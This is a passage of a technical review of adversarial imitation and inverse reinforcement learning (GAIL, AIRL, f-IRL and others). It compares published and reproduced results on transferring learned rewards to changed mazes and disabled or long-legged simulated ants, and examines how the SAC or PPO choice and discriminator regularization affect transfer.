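The copied policy in Fu and colleagues' transfer tests came from GAIL, not from behavioral cloning. GAIL trains a policy by running it in the source environment, where it can learn to correct its own mistakes. A cloned policy is trained only on the expert's data, so a small error can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it is likely to make a larger one. Ho and Ermon found that cloning needed much more expert data than GAIL on most of the simulated robots, even when the environment didn't change.

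In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) ran cloned policies under changed dynamics. They recorded experts at 50%, 100% and 150% of normal gravity, trained one policy on all the recordings, and tested it at 21 settings across that range. They did the same with the robot's mass. The table gives the average returns, including for two GAIL variants, one with a single discriminator for all three settings and one with a separate discriminator for each.

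| Robot and change | Cloning | GAIL, one discriminator | GAIL, three discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, gravity | 799 | 2,905 | 2,534 |
| Hopper, mass | 411 | 3,100 | 1,526 |
| Ant, gravity | 2,189 | 3,882 | 3,620 |
| Ant, mass | 4,057 | 4,369 | 4,055 |

Cloning usually does far worse, but on the ant with changed mass it performs about as well as one GAIL variant. Access was again unequal, because the GAIL policies were trained in all three settings, while the cloned policy never acted in any of them during training. The recordings may also have conflicted, because experts adapted to different gravity can take different actions in the same state, and a cloned policy tends to average them. The low scores therefore don't cleanly measure how well a policy cloned in one environment copes with another.

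Chae and colleagues also trained GAIL at a single gravity setting and ran the policy at others. Performance collapsed quickly on Hopper but declined only mildly on the ant, so an ant policy can still work after some changes in the physics. Disabling two legs is a harsher test because half the policy's commands then have no effect.

Reusing a copied policy can work better than learning a reward when the change is mild. Luo, Cao and Yu changed gravity and the ant's joint damping, and the GAIL policy, without retraining, scored much higher than a new policy trained on the reward from their own method. They suggest that the ant's many state and action dimensions made it hard to remove information about the old dynamics from the reward.

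### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give every method the same number of steps in the target environment and the same reinforcement learning algorithm. GAIL could, for example, use those steps to train a new policy on its frozen discriminator, fine-tune its old policy on that discriminator, or continue adversarial training with the old demonstrations. The last option would update the discriminator as the policy changes. GAIL would probably still do poorly on the disabled ant, because the discriminator would reward the ant for reproducing a four-legged gait that its body can no longer perform.

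The discriminators should also be trained the same way. Fu and colleagues list only AIRL and GAN-GCL as using data from older policies to reduce forgetting, so a frozen GAIL discriminator from their runs might do badly partly because it was trained without that data.

Fine-tuning AIRL's old policy on g would instead test whether a new policy has to start from scratch. Ho and Ermon expected that starting GAIL from a cloned policy would save a lot of practice. A copied policy could just as well be a bad start on the disabled ant, because it already strongly favors running sideways and the successful gait requires the ant to turn first. Szot and colleagues fine-tuned old policies on learned rewards in their robot-arm task and reported that their own method still beat the alternatives. The arm's dynamics did not change, so their result does not settle the question for the ant.

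### What the state-only reward costs without transfer

When the environment does not change, GAIL does well and AIRL's state-only reward can be a handicap. Fu and colleagues' imitation benchmark covers the ant, Half-Cheetah and two other tasks, with 50 demonstrations for each method. The next table shows the scores for all four tasks on a scale where 0% is a random policy and 100% is the expert.

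| Task | GAIL | AIRL, state-action reward | AIRL, state-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Swimmer | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Ant | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| Half-Cheetah | 94% | 101% | 67% |

Removing the action from the reward lowers the score only slightly on Pendulum and Swimmer, but by 9 points on the ant and 34 on Half-Cheetah. Fu and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible explanation is a penalty for large actions, which a state-only reward cannot express. But if g was linear in this benchmark as well, the state-action reward could not express that penalty either, because a linear term cannot penalize strong pushes in both directions. Fu and colleagues call the state-action version "unrestricted", which may mean that it was a more flexible function.

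The performance lost by leaving the action out of the reward also varies between implementations. Luo, Cao and Yu used a neural network for g and eight demonstrations per task. On Half-Cheetah, their state-only version scored 4,245 and their state-action version 4,096, both above the expert's 3,930. On Walker2d, another two-legged robot, the state-only version scored 2,150, against 3,400 for the state-action version and 3,272 for the expert. Leaving out the action therefore does not always cause the large loss on Half-Cheetah seen in Fu and colleagues' benchmark, but choosing a state-only reward for transfer may still lower performance in the original environment.

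## Have later studies reproduced the transfer results?

Later studies have only partly reproduced the transfer results. In 2018, one group re-ran the maze and disabled-ant tests with TRPO, the original algorithm, and found nearly the same pattern. AIRL's state-only reward worked in the maze and reached about 41% of the ground-truth score on the disabled ant. Two groups that replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC) in 2020 got worse results. One solved the maze but not the ant. The other could not match the published ant score and reported the original number in its own table.

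### A close match with TRPO

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran both versions of AIRL as baselines for their own method, EAIRL. They trained with TRPO, used the hyperparameters Fu and colleagues suggested, and ran five trials with different random seeds. They do not say whose code they used for the baselines, but their public *inverse rl* repository adapts the code that Fu, Luo and Levine released. This independent group therefore probably ran the baselines with code derived from the original, so a bug in the original could have carried over.

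The table gives their means and standard deviations after retraining in the changed environment:

| Reward used for retraining | Depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | State and action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |
| AIRL | State | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| EAIRL | State and action | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.43 ± 43.17 |
| Ground-truth run | True reward | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.66 ± 14.38 |

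In Qureshi and colleagues' ant experiment, the state-only reward led to 41% of the ground-truth score, the same fraction as in Fu and colleagues' original. The state-only and ground-truth scores were each about a third higher than the original 130.3 and 315.5. This may be partly because Qureshi and colleagues used 20,000 steps for each TRPO update, while the original used 10,000.

The original paper reported no spread, so its mean for the ant could have averaged a few successes with several failures. The standard deviations in the re-run rule out such a mix there. In a set of five runs with a standard deviation of 27.31, no run can lie more than about 55 points from the mean, so all five ants trained on the state-only reward scored between about 121 and 230. None failed or came near 432.66, so whatever holds the score down seems to affect every run. By the same calculation, no ant trained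 on the state-action reward scored above about 75, which is lower than every state-only score.

The maze results match the original less closely. AIRL's state-only score is close to the original −8.82, but the ground-truth run scored much higher than the original's −8.45. On a scale where the state-action reward's score is 0% and the ground-truth run's is 100%, the state-only reward reaches 98% in the original experiment but only 78% in the later one. The original's near-perfect maze result may be partly due to a weak ground-truth run.

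Qureshi and colleagues also report that policies trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively, and that the ant sometimes flipped over after a few steps. They attribute this to the lack of a penalty for large actions in the learned reward.

Fu and colleagues used a linear g, which might explain much of the successful transfer because it kept the reward simple. For the reward function, Qureshi and colleagues list a two-layer network with 32 units, which they apparently used in their re-run of AIRL as well as in their own method. If so, the ant result does not depend on a linear reward.

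The ordinary imitation results matched the original less closely. With 20 demonstrations, state-only AIRL reached 29% of the expert's score on the intact ant and 6% on Half-Cheetah, compared with 71% and 49% in the original. The settings differed because Qureshi and colleagues lowered the entropy weight from 0.1 to 0.001 for their imitation runs. They kept it at 0.1 when learning rewards for transfer, so the poor imitation scores do not measure the policies trained alongside the transferred rewards.

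### How EAIRL transferred an action-dependent reward

EAIRL's result fits poorly with the theory behind AIRL, in which a reward should depend only on the state to transfer reliably to new dynamics. EAIRL's reward depends on the action, yet a policy trained on it scored 81% of the ground-truth score on the disabled ant, about twice what AIRL's state-only reward achieved.

The E stands for empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's action and the next state. In a deterministic environment, this equals the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in one step. Empowerment is log 4 ≈ 1.39 at a junction with four exits and 0 at a dead end where every action leaves the agent in place.

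Qureshi and colleagues estimate empowerment during training and use it as the shaping potential:

1. An inverse model, q(a | s, s′), learns to guess which action took the agent from s to s′.
2. A function Φ(s) learns to make log π(a | s) + Φ(s) match log q(a | s, s′). Φ is the empowerment estimate.
3. The discriminator uses f = g(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but its training changes only g.
4. The policy trains on AIRL's usual signal, minus a penalty for any mismatch left over from step 2.

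EAIRL closes off the solution in which g is just the expert's log policy and the potential is zero, because the discriminator cannot change Φ. This still doesn't lead to the true reward. If training reached AIRL's ideal optimum, where f equals log π_E, then in a deterministic environment g would be

g(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)

This is Cao and colleagues' general formula for rewards that fit the expert's policy, with empowerment in place of the free function v. It gives the true reward only if empowerment equals the expert's value function. There is little reason to expect that, because empowerment measures how many different states the ant could reach next, while the value function depends on how well the ant will run.

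The identifiability theory doesn't explain why EAIRL's reward transferred. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the penalty in step 4 keeps the policy from copying the demonstrations too closely. In their derivation, the penalty cancels the −Φ(s) in the shaping term and leaves a bonus for reaching states with high empowerment. The bonus may lead the learner to visit more varied states, which would train g on more of the states a disabled ant later encounters. They did not test EAIRL with a state-only reward, or with the new potential but no penalty, so it is unclear which part of the method helped.

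### Replacing TRPO with SAC

Arnob reimplemented AIRL in 2020, extending code from a project to reproduce Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an off-policy relative of GAIL. Off-policy training reuses stored data from earlier policies, so it needs far fewer new steps in the environment. Arnob trained the policy with SAC on 50 demonstrations and ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

AIRL's usual signal for the policy, f − log π(a | s), did not work well with SAC. Arnob tried four rules that varied whether g takes the action as an input and whether the policy trains on the full signal or on g alone.

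| Policy trains on | g depends on state | g depends on state and action |
|---|---|---|
| f − log π(a \| s) | Tried | Tried |
| g alone | Best imitation | Tried |

The winning rule did far better than the other three on the intact ant. That comparison used a single seed, and Arnob considered the difference too large to need more. (The paper's text and formulas are inconsistent about which of the two f − log π rules includes the action, but this does not affect which rule won.) The result reverses Fu and colleagues' finding that a state-action reward leads to better imitation.

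A plausible reason for the trouble with f − log π is that SAC already adds an entropy bonus, so the −log π term counts entropy twice. That term can also give outdated actions a very large reward. The ant's policy is roughly a bell curve in each of eight motor commands. If a stored action lies three standard deviations from the current mean in all eight, −log π is 36 higher than it would be for the mean action. Unless f is lower by a similar amount, SAC will learn to assign the outdated action a high value. TRPO mostly avoids this problem because it learns from actions that the current policy has just taken.

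Arnob also changed how an episode ends, so that the learned reward would not favor long or short episodes by accident. The end counts as a state with its own learned reward, r_end, which the agent would collect forever:

return at the final step = r(s, a) + γ r_end / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, an r_end of −0.1 lowers the return by 9.9. With these changes, AIRL imitated better than Discriminator-Actor-Critic on Hopper and Walker2d, and about as well on Half-Cheetah and the standard ant.

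Transfer went less well than imitation. In the shifted maze, the retrained policy completed the task, but its performance varied a lot. On the disabled ant, the retrained policy failed to learn to move forward, even though AIRL had imitated the expert well on the intact ant.

Arnob then tried two remedies. The first built the policy from four or eight simpler policies, weighted by a gating network. Using eight reduced the variation in the maze results, but the ant still failed with the composite policy. The second let an expert act for up to 100 steps before the learner took over, so that the learner started in useful places. This also helped in the maze, but the expert's help makes the test easier than the original.

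The ant failure does not show that the learned reward was wrong. Arnob describes retraining the policy learned in the source environment and notes that such a policy explores little, whereas Fu and colleagues trained a new policy. The old gait may have been a poor starting point, so the same reward might have worked with a new policy. Arnob also used the same hyperparameters for all environments, without tuning them for the ant.

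Arnob offers a different explanation, that the proportions of the disabled ant's legs may have made relearning easier in the original experiment. That could be true of the task, but it cannot explain why one study succeeded and the other failed if both used the same ant.

### The original score in a later table

*f-IRL* is the source most likely to give the impression that someone had confirmed the ant result. Its comparison for the disabled ant lists these scores:

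| Method | Score listed | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, policy transfer | −29.9 | Fu and colleagues' maze result, copied by mistake |
| AIRL | 130.3 | Fu and colleagues |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 145.5 | New run with SAC |
| f-IRL | 141.1 | New run with SAC |
| Ground-truth run | 315.5 | Same as Fu and colleagues' TRPO run |

An appendix explains that the team ran AIRL on this task but "couldn't match the performance reported", so they took the AIRL and GAIL scores from the original paper. They do not give the score from their own AIRL run. Treating the 130.3 in this table as a second measurement would count the original result twice and overlook the team's failed attempt to reproduce it.

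The same implementation had already performed poorly without any transfer. The team rewrote AIRL to use SAC, with a state-only reward, and tuned its learning rates and the amount of stored data separately for each robot. Over three seeds, it averaged 19% of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah and 1% or less on Hopper, Walker2d and the ant. Using 16 demonstrations instead of one made no difference. *f-IRL* cites two earlier papers with similar findings.

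A method that cannot imitate the expert has probably not learned a useful reward, so this failure is weak evidence about whether AIRL's rewards survive a change in dynamics. SAC alone cannot explain the failure, because Arnob's SAC version imitated well on the same four robots. That version trained the policy on g alone, learned a reward for the end of an episode and penalized steep gradients in the discriminator. Any of these might explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues later succeeded with PPO, which is on-policy like TRPO.

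### What the two new ant scores add

The new results in *f-IRL* support state-only rewards more than they support AIRL. Both of its successful methods learn a reward that depends only on the state, and neither needs a shaping term. They alternate between training a SAC policy on the current reward and adjusting the reward.

The maximum-entropy method is the classic one, which raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. The f-IRL method tries to make the two distributions of visited states, ρ_E and ρ_π, match. Write T for the number of steps and α for the entropy weight. The gradient of the mismatch L with respect to the reward's parameters is then

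∇L = (1 / αT) Cov( Σ h( ρ_E(s_t) / ρ_π(s_t) ), Σ ∇r(s_t) )

The function h is decreasing, and its form depends on the chosen measure of mismatch. The covariance is over the learner's trajectories. In effect, the update raises the reward along trajectories that pass through many states the expert favors. The learner's early trajectories may contain few such states, so in practice the team mixed in the expert's trajectories.

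Rewards from these two methods trained the disabled ant to crawl forward. Their scores of 141.1 and 145.5 are slightly higher than AIRL's 130.3, but the scores cannot be used to rank the methods because the demonstrations came from different experts, the policies were trained with different algorithms, and none of the three scores has a standard deviation. The number of demonstrations is also uncertain, since *f-IRL* gives it as 16 in one place and 32 in another.

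An appendix reports a higher score for f-IRL, 232.5, with up to 50 demonstrations, and concludes that f-IRL beats the other methods by a large margin. But that score is from the best seed, while the AIRL score beside it is an average over five runs, so some of the margin comes from selecting the best f-IRL run.

### What does 130.3 mean if the disabled ant can score 1,089?

Arnob reports an average of 1,089 over ten seeds for SAC trained on the true reward for a million steps, about three and a half times the 315.5 from the original ground-truth run.

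The two ant scores are comparable only if the environments are the same. Arnob says the environments come from Fu and colleagues and describes the same kind of change to the legs. The ground-truth scores in the maze are also similar (−7.33 and −8.45), which suggests that at least the maze was the same. But neither paper gives the episode length, and a score is the sum over every step of an episode, so an ant that crawls at a constant speed scores twice as much in 1,000 steps as in 500.

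If longer episodes were the whole explanation, they should raise the intact ant's score by a similar factor. Arnob's SAC expert scored 2,430 on the intact ant, only 1.6 times the TRPO expert's 1,537.9 in the original imitation benchmark. This suggests that SAC found a better way to crawl. This rough check assumes that the original benchmark used the same modified ant as the transfer test, which Fu and colleagues do not state.

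Here are the ant scores side by side:

| Study | Algorithm | Trained on | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | TRPO | True reward | 315.5 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | TRPO | True reward | 432.7 |
| Arnob | SAC | True reward | 1,089 |
| Fu and colleagues | TRPO | AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | TRPO | AIRL's state-only reward | 175.5 |
| *f-IRL* | SAC | f-IRL's reward | 141.1 |
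| *f-IRL* | SAC | Maximum-entropy IRL's reward | 145.5 |

If the environments do match, 130.3 is only 12% of SAC's score, which means that the ant crawled slowly. That percentage is the right one for judging the robot's behavior, but it is too harsh a measure of the learned reward because part of the shortfall is due to TRPO. Even with the true reward, TRPO reached only 315.5. The score of 130.3 is 41% of that, which is a fairer measure of how much was lost by learning the reward.

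A better algorithm might narrow or widen that gap. If SAC trained on AIRL's original linear reward scored near 1,000, that would mean the reward was essentially right and TRPO had failed to optimize it, whereas a score still near 130 would mean the reward itself limits how well the ant can do.

The last two rows of the table suggest the less favorable answer, though for other methods' rewards. SAC is strong enough to reach 1,089 on the true reward, yet it reached only about 145 on two learned ones. On this reading, *f-IRL* compares its scores with the wrong reference. A score of 141.1 is 45% of the 315.5 that TRPO reached on the true reward, but only 13% of SAC's 1,089. The *f-IRL* team used the released environment code but reported no SAC run on the true reward, so the 13% also depends on Arnob's environment matching theirs.

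### Tests on other ants and of other methods

*oIRL* (2020) reports a result that is easy to mistake for a replication. The paper extends AIRL by splitting a policy into several sub-policies, each with its own learned reward, and uses ordinary AIRL as a baseline. On an ant with one shortened leg, AIRL scored 134.3, which is 40% of the 335.4 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. That percentage is almost exactly the same as the original figure.

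The resemblance is a coincidence, because this experiment ran AIRL's old policy on the new body without retraining it on the learned reward. It therefore tests policy transfer, as Fu and colleagues did with GAIL. It shows that a copied policy can partly succeed when only one leg changes. On an ant whose legs were all twice as long, the same approach scored −11.6, compared with 142.9 for the ground-truth run. It scored 0.64 out of 1 in a grid maze where the gap in a row of lava had moved, and 0.11 in another maze with a moved barrier.

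In *OPIRL*, Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) followed Arnob in adapting AIRL to learn from stored data. They kept AIRL's discriminator but rewrote the policy's objective so that it no longer needs fresh samples from the current policy. Like Arnob, they dropped the log π and shaping terms and trained the policy on the reward alone. Ordinary AIRL was again a weak baseline, failing on almost all of the imitation tasks except Half-Cheetah and Walker2d, although the team tuned its learning rates. The walking robots had only one demonstration each, compared with 50 in the original benchmark.

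Hoshino and colleagues report that their rewards transferred to environments where earlier methods tended to fail. Their tests include the maze with its opening on the right and the long-legged ant. If ordinary AIRL had not learned to imitate in the source environment, its failure after the environment changed is evidence about its training, not about the state-only restriction.

Two methods from 2022 have the same goal but don't use a discriminator. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) splits the cost (a reward with its sign reversed) into a learned part that depends on the state and a fixed penalty for large control inputs. The algorithm compares the expert's path with the best plan for the next few steps, then moves forward and repeats. This avoids solving the whole task after every update, but the simulator must be able to restart from any point along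 the path.

Xu and colleagues report that their method outperformed several leading IRL algorithms on most benchmark tasks, and that the learned cost still worked when they changed the amount of noise in the controls. More noise changes the dynamics because the same command can lead to a wider range of next states. This change is much milder than disabling a leg, since each command still has the same effect on average. The fixed control penalty is relevant to the ant because Qureshi and colleagues blamed the flips on the lack of such a penalty.

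*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) addresses unstable training. Its algorithm looks for the reward under which an entropy-regularized agent would most probably have produced the demonstrations, and the paper bounds how long this takes, even when the reward is a neural network. AIRL has no such guarantee, and several of the failed re-runs look like failures to train. But many rewards can fit the same demonstrations, so reliable training does not by itself identify the true one, and the paper acknowledges limits on identifiability.

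### Which results count as reproductions?

A later result reproduces the original claim only if researchers learned a reward with AIRL in the source environment and then used that reward to train a policy in the changed environment. By that standard, two groups have supported the maze result and one has supported the ant result.

| Study | Code and algorithm | Seeds | Maze | Disabled ant | Status |
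|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qureshi and colleagues | Probably adapted from the original; TRPO | 5 | −8.07, with −4.98 for the true reward | 175.5, with 432.7 for the true reward | Reproduced both |
| Arnob | New; SAC | 10 | Solved, with high variance | Failed | Reproduced the maze only |
| *f-IRL*, its own AIRL run | New; SAC | 3 on the standard tasks | Not tested | Fell short of 130.3 | Failed on the ant |
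| *f-IRL*, the AIRL score in its table | Original run; TRPO | 5 | – | 130.3 | Reprinted |
| *oIRL* | AIRL's old policy, not retrained | – | Different mazes | Different ants | Tests policy transfer |

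## Which training choices decide whether the learned reward transfers?

In direct comparisons, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the regularization of the discriminator have both changed how well a learned reward transfers. In the broadest comparison, rewards learned with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, transferred well, while rewards learned with SAC did not. Neither of the two published explanations accounts for this difference. Researchers have tested several other choices, including how episodes end, only for their effect on imitation. Without the true reward, there is also no simple way to tell which settings worked, because the settings that give the best imitation can give the worst transfer.

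### PPO or SAC in each stage

AIRL needs a reinforcement learning algorithm twice, once in the source environment and once in the target environment. In their March 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues varied the two separately. In each stage they used either SAC or proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy relative of TRPO, which makes four combinations. They tested each one on five pairs of environments:

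| Source | Target |
|---|---|
| Maze with one barrier | Same maze with the barrier moved |
| Maze with one barrier | Maze with several barriers |
| Maze with a double barrier | Same maze with one more barrier |
| Ant | Ant with disabled legs |
| Ant | Ant with legs twice as long |

SAC agents trained on the true reward provided the demonstrations. The ant expert averaged 2,519, close to the 2,430 of Arnob's SAC expert, so the two teams probably used much the same ant. The outcome over five seeds was:

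| Reward learned with | New policy trained with SAC | New policy trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Best on all five pairs | Good on the first pair, weaker on the rest |
| SAC | Poor | Poor |

The best combination also beat Hoshino and colleagues' off-policy method OPIRL and a cloned policy run in the target environment without retraining.

Zhang and colleagues report these results only as learning curves. They write that the best combination closely matches SAC trained on the true reward, but the scales of their plots suggest a larger gap for the ants. The plot for the disabled ant runs to 800 when it includes SAC on the true reward and to 600 when it shows only the best combination. For the long-legged ant, the two scales run to 3,000 and 1,750. Even so, a score of several hundred on the disabled ant would be well above the 130.3 and 175.5 that the two TRPO studies reached with AIRL's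 reward.

The comparison of target algorithms is fairly well controlled, because both train on the same learned rewards, but the curves stop at 1 million steps. In the source environments, PPO had needed about 4 million steps in the mazes and 9 million on the ant before the team considered the reward learned. PPO may therefore do badly in the target only because training stopped too early. That would still matter to anyone with a limited number of training steps, but it would not mean that PPO eventually learns a worse policy.

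The comparison of source algorithms is less conclusive because SAC and PPO trained for different numbers of steps. SAC learned its rewards over 1.5 million steps in the mazes and 3 million on the ant, whereas PPO had 5 million and 10 million. The team chose these lengths so that imitation would converge in each case. That is reasonable for judging imitation, but a discriminator may need more training than the policy does, and using the same number of steps for both algorithms would have removed this doubt.

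Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the good results depended on when reward training stopped. They took six versions of the PPO-learned reward from the last million steps of training, five at random points and one at the end, and trained new policies on each. All six worked consistently in all five pairs. The results also remained good when they cut the stored expert data from 1 million steps to 10,000. They did not compare different checkpoints of the SAC-learned rewards, so an earlier or later SAC reward might have transferred better than the one they used.

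### Is SAC's entropy bonus to blame?

The March paper attributes the poor SAC rewards to the entropy bonus. Its Theorem 1 considers an expert that is optimal for a state-only reward r without any bonus, and a SAC learner that recovers a reward r′ under which the expert's policy is optimal with a bonus of weight α. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γα E[log π(a′ | s′)]

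where f is an arbitrary function of the state. The last term depends on the policy, which depends on the dynamics, so the learned reward cannot be free of the dynamics. With PPO, the argument goes, there is no such term.

The two assumptions are almost incompatible. An optimal agent without an entropy bonus never takes an inferior action, while one with the bonus takes every action with positive probability. When there are finitely many actions, no finite reward can make the agent with the bonus behave exactly like the one without it, unless all actions are equally good in every state.

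The assumption about the expert also doesn't match the experiments, where the experts were SAC agents and so maximized an entropy bonus too. If the expert's Bellman equation includes the bonus, the same log π term appears on both sides and cancels. A different weight on the expert's bonus would only rescale the reward. Fu and colleagues also used an entropy bonus with TRPO, and their state-only rewards transferred.

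An excessive bonus could still do damage in another way, by making the learner more random than the expert. Until the two behave alike, the best f includes a bonus, log(ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s)), for states that the expert visits more often than the learner. In a deterministic, decomposable environment with a state-only g, that bonus ends up in the reward:

g(s) = r(s) + log( ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s) ) + constant

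If the learner visits a state half as often as the expert does, the reward for that state is too high by log 2 ≈ 0.69. This error depends on where the two agents went in the old environment, and it carries over to the new one as part of g. But any imperfect imitation causes it, whether the learner uses PPO or SAC. In the March paper, SAC imitated the expert better and faster than PPO over the same number of steps, so the error should, if anything, have been smaller with SAC.

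### Is off-policy data to blame?

In their October 2024 paper, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou repeat the transfer experiments but replace the explanation. They now attribute the failure to importance sampling, a correction for learning about one policy from another policy's data. It multiplies each sample by the ratio

π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

where π_b is the policy that collected the data. The ratio averages 1, but its variance grows as the two policies move apart. According to the paper, this variance destabilizes SAC's updates and so interferes with recovering the reward, while an on-policy method has a ratio of exactly 1.

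Standard SAC uses no importance-sampling ratios. It learns the value of a stored action from the stored next state and an action freshly sampled from the current policy, so it needs no correction for which policy chose the stored action. The update written in the paper takes a maximum over next actions, as in Q-learning, which doesn't need the ratio for a single step either. PPO does use a ratio between the new policy and the one that collected the latest batch, and clips it to keep updates small. The variance formula in the argument also requires the ratio to be independent of the quantity it multiplies, but both depend on the same action.

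Unstable updates should have harmed imitation too, yet SAC did better at imitation.

Old data can distort AIRL's reward by a simpler route, through the discriminator. Suppose the discriminator trains on stored samples from older policies, with state frequencies ρ_b and action probabilities π_b, while its formula contains the current policy π. Solving for the best f then gives

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log( ρ_E(s) / ρ_b(s) ) + log( π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) )

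The last term should not be there. If the current policy takes an action 80% of the time and the stored data contain it 40% of the time, f is too high by 0.69. Fu and colleagues keep samples from the previous 20 iterations, which has the same flaw, but TRPO changes the policy slowly, so the ratio of the two probabilities probably stays closer to 1. Neither paper tests this.

Other results suggest that SAC does not always need to be avoided in the source stage. Arnob used SAC to learn a reward that solved the shifted maze, and both new methods in *f-IRL* used it to learn rewards that made the disabled ant crawl.

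Turning off SAC's entropy bonus, or giving PPO the same bonus, would show whether entropy matters. Training the SAC version's discriminator only on fresh data would show whether stored samples matter. Zhang and colleagues came closest to these tests with TD3, an off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus. In ten runs on the one-barrier maze, TD3's returns varied widely, which they attribute to vanishing gradients. Because it failed to imitate the expert, they could not learn anything about transfer.

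### Which function did the new policy train on?

Both papers describe the same transfer procedure. The new policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s), whereas Fu and colleagues use g alone. The described steps do not specify whether π is the old policy, frozen along with the discriminator, or the new policy as it trains. Settling this would require checking the released code.

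The two-state world, with the actions "stay" and "switch", shows how much training choices affect transfer. The expert moves to the rewarded state 71.1% of the time. The table gives how often a new policy does so, assuming a perfectly trained discriminator and an entropy bonus with weight 1 in the target stage.

| New policy trains on | Original world | Actions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| g | 71% | 71% |
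| f − log π, with the new policy as π | 61% | 61% |
| f − log π, with the old policy as π | 50% | 86% |

If π is the new policy, the −log π term adds a second entropy bonus to SAC's own, which makes behavior more random but doesn't change the goal. If π is the old policy, the signal is zero for every transition in the original world, because f equals log π there. After the swap, the signal rewards the agent for doing what the old policy avoided. This happens to work when every action has reversed its effect, but it would work poorly on an ant whose two working legs still respond as before.

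On either reading, f includes the shaping term h, so the experiments do not test g by itself. Different combinations of g and h can produce the same f on every transition that occurred in the source environment, so f may train a good policy even when g is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' results show that the whole procedure can transfer, but they are weaker evidence that AIRL separated the reward from the dynamics. Fu and colleagues tested that separation by transferring g.

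### Keeping the discriminator from memorizing

A discriminator trained on few demonstrations can memorize them. It then gives nearly the same low score to everything the policy does, so the policy gets little signal about which attempts were better.

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, found that the discriminator overfit when they applied AIRL to images. Their inputs had 28,224 dimensions, whereas even a simulated humanoid has only 376, and they had eight demonstrations per game. They measured overfitting by showing the discriminator new samples from the expert. If it rejects more than half of them, it has learned to recognize the particular demonstrations rather than the expert's behavior.

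Their main remedy was to train the discriminator on more data from the policy. Each discriminator update had used a single stretch of 1,024 steps, so they pooled samples from several policy updates instead. They also rescaled the learned reward to a fixed mean and standard deviation after each discriminator update, because the policy's value estimates came from earlier rewards whose scale might have differed. In Catcher, a game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions came close to the expert, and the larger dataset helped most. Letting the reward depend on the action made little difference. In Enduro, a racing game, the basic version scored zero, and the improved versions scored some points but far fewer than the expert's 400 or more.

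Tucker and colleagues say AIRL's original implementation left out older samples, although Fu and colleagues' appendix lists samples from the previous 20 iterations. When comparing AIRL results, it helps to check which version each study ran. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, a 2020 paper on algorithmically generated game levels, adopted the same two remedies, standardizing the reward and training the policy several times per discriminator update.

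The video-game experiments measure imitation only. For transfer, the best evidence on regularization comes from Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*. Their method limits how much information about its input the discriminator can use. An encoder turns each input x into a bell-shaped distribution E(z | x) over codes z, and the discriminator sees only a code drawn from it. Training enforces an average limit

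E[ KL( E(z | x) ‖ r(z) ) ] ≤ I_c

where r(z) is a standard bell curve and the KL divergence measures how far the code's distribution departs from it. A weight β rises when the encoder exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. With a tight limit, the codes for the expert's and the learner's data must overlap, so the discriminator cannot separate them perfectly and its output changes gradually from one to the other.

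Peng and colleagues added this bottleneck to both g and h and tested the rewards in two mazes. The C-maze comes from Fu and colleagues, and the S-maze has two internal walls. In each, they learned a reward, flipped the maze from left to right and trained a new policy. They also tried a gradient penalty, which penalizes steep changes in the discriminator's output near the expert's data. The table shows means and standard deviations over five runs.

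| Method | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL, gradient penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
| AIRL, encoder without the limit (β = 0) | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL, bottleneck | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| AIRL, bottleneck and gradient penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert that gave the demonstrations | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the C-maze, plain AIRL sometimes overfitted and failed to transfer. A gradient penalty alone was enough to prevent this, and adding the bottleneck gave no further improvement. The score with the penalty is close to the −8.82 that Fu and colleagues originally reported, though they don't mention using a gradient penalty.

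In the S-maze, AIRL was too unstable to learn a meaningful reward, and adding the gradient penalty alone did not help. With both the penalty and the information limit, the new policy matched the expert. Peng and colleagues credit the information limit because scores fell in both mazes when they removed it. The evidence is convincing in the C-maze, where the drop is more than four standard errors, but in the S-maze the drop is only about half a standard error. The encoder without the limit already scored 62.3 there, so something else about that version, perhaps the noise in the codes or the different network, must account for much of the improvement over plain AIRL.

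Smoothness plausibly matters more for transfer than for imitation, because a new policy has to use a fixed reward to find its way through parts of the maze that the expert never entered. But the tests cover only mazes with two-dimensional observations, and the gradient penalty weight was ten times larger in the C-maze than in the S-maze. These results therefore don't provide a setting that could be reused for the ant.

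### When an episode can end early

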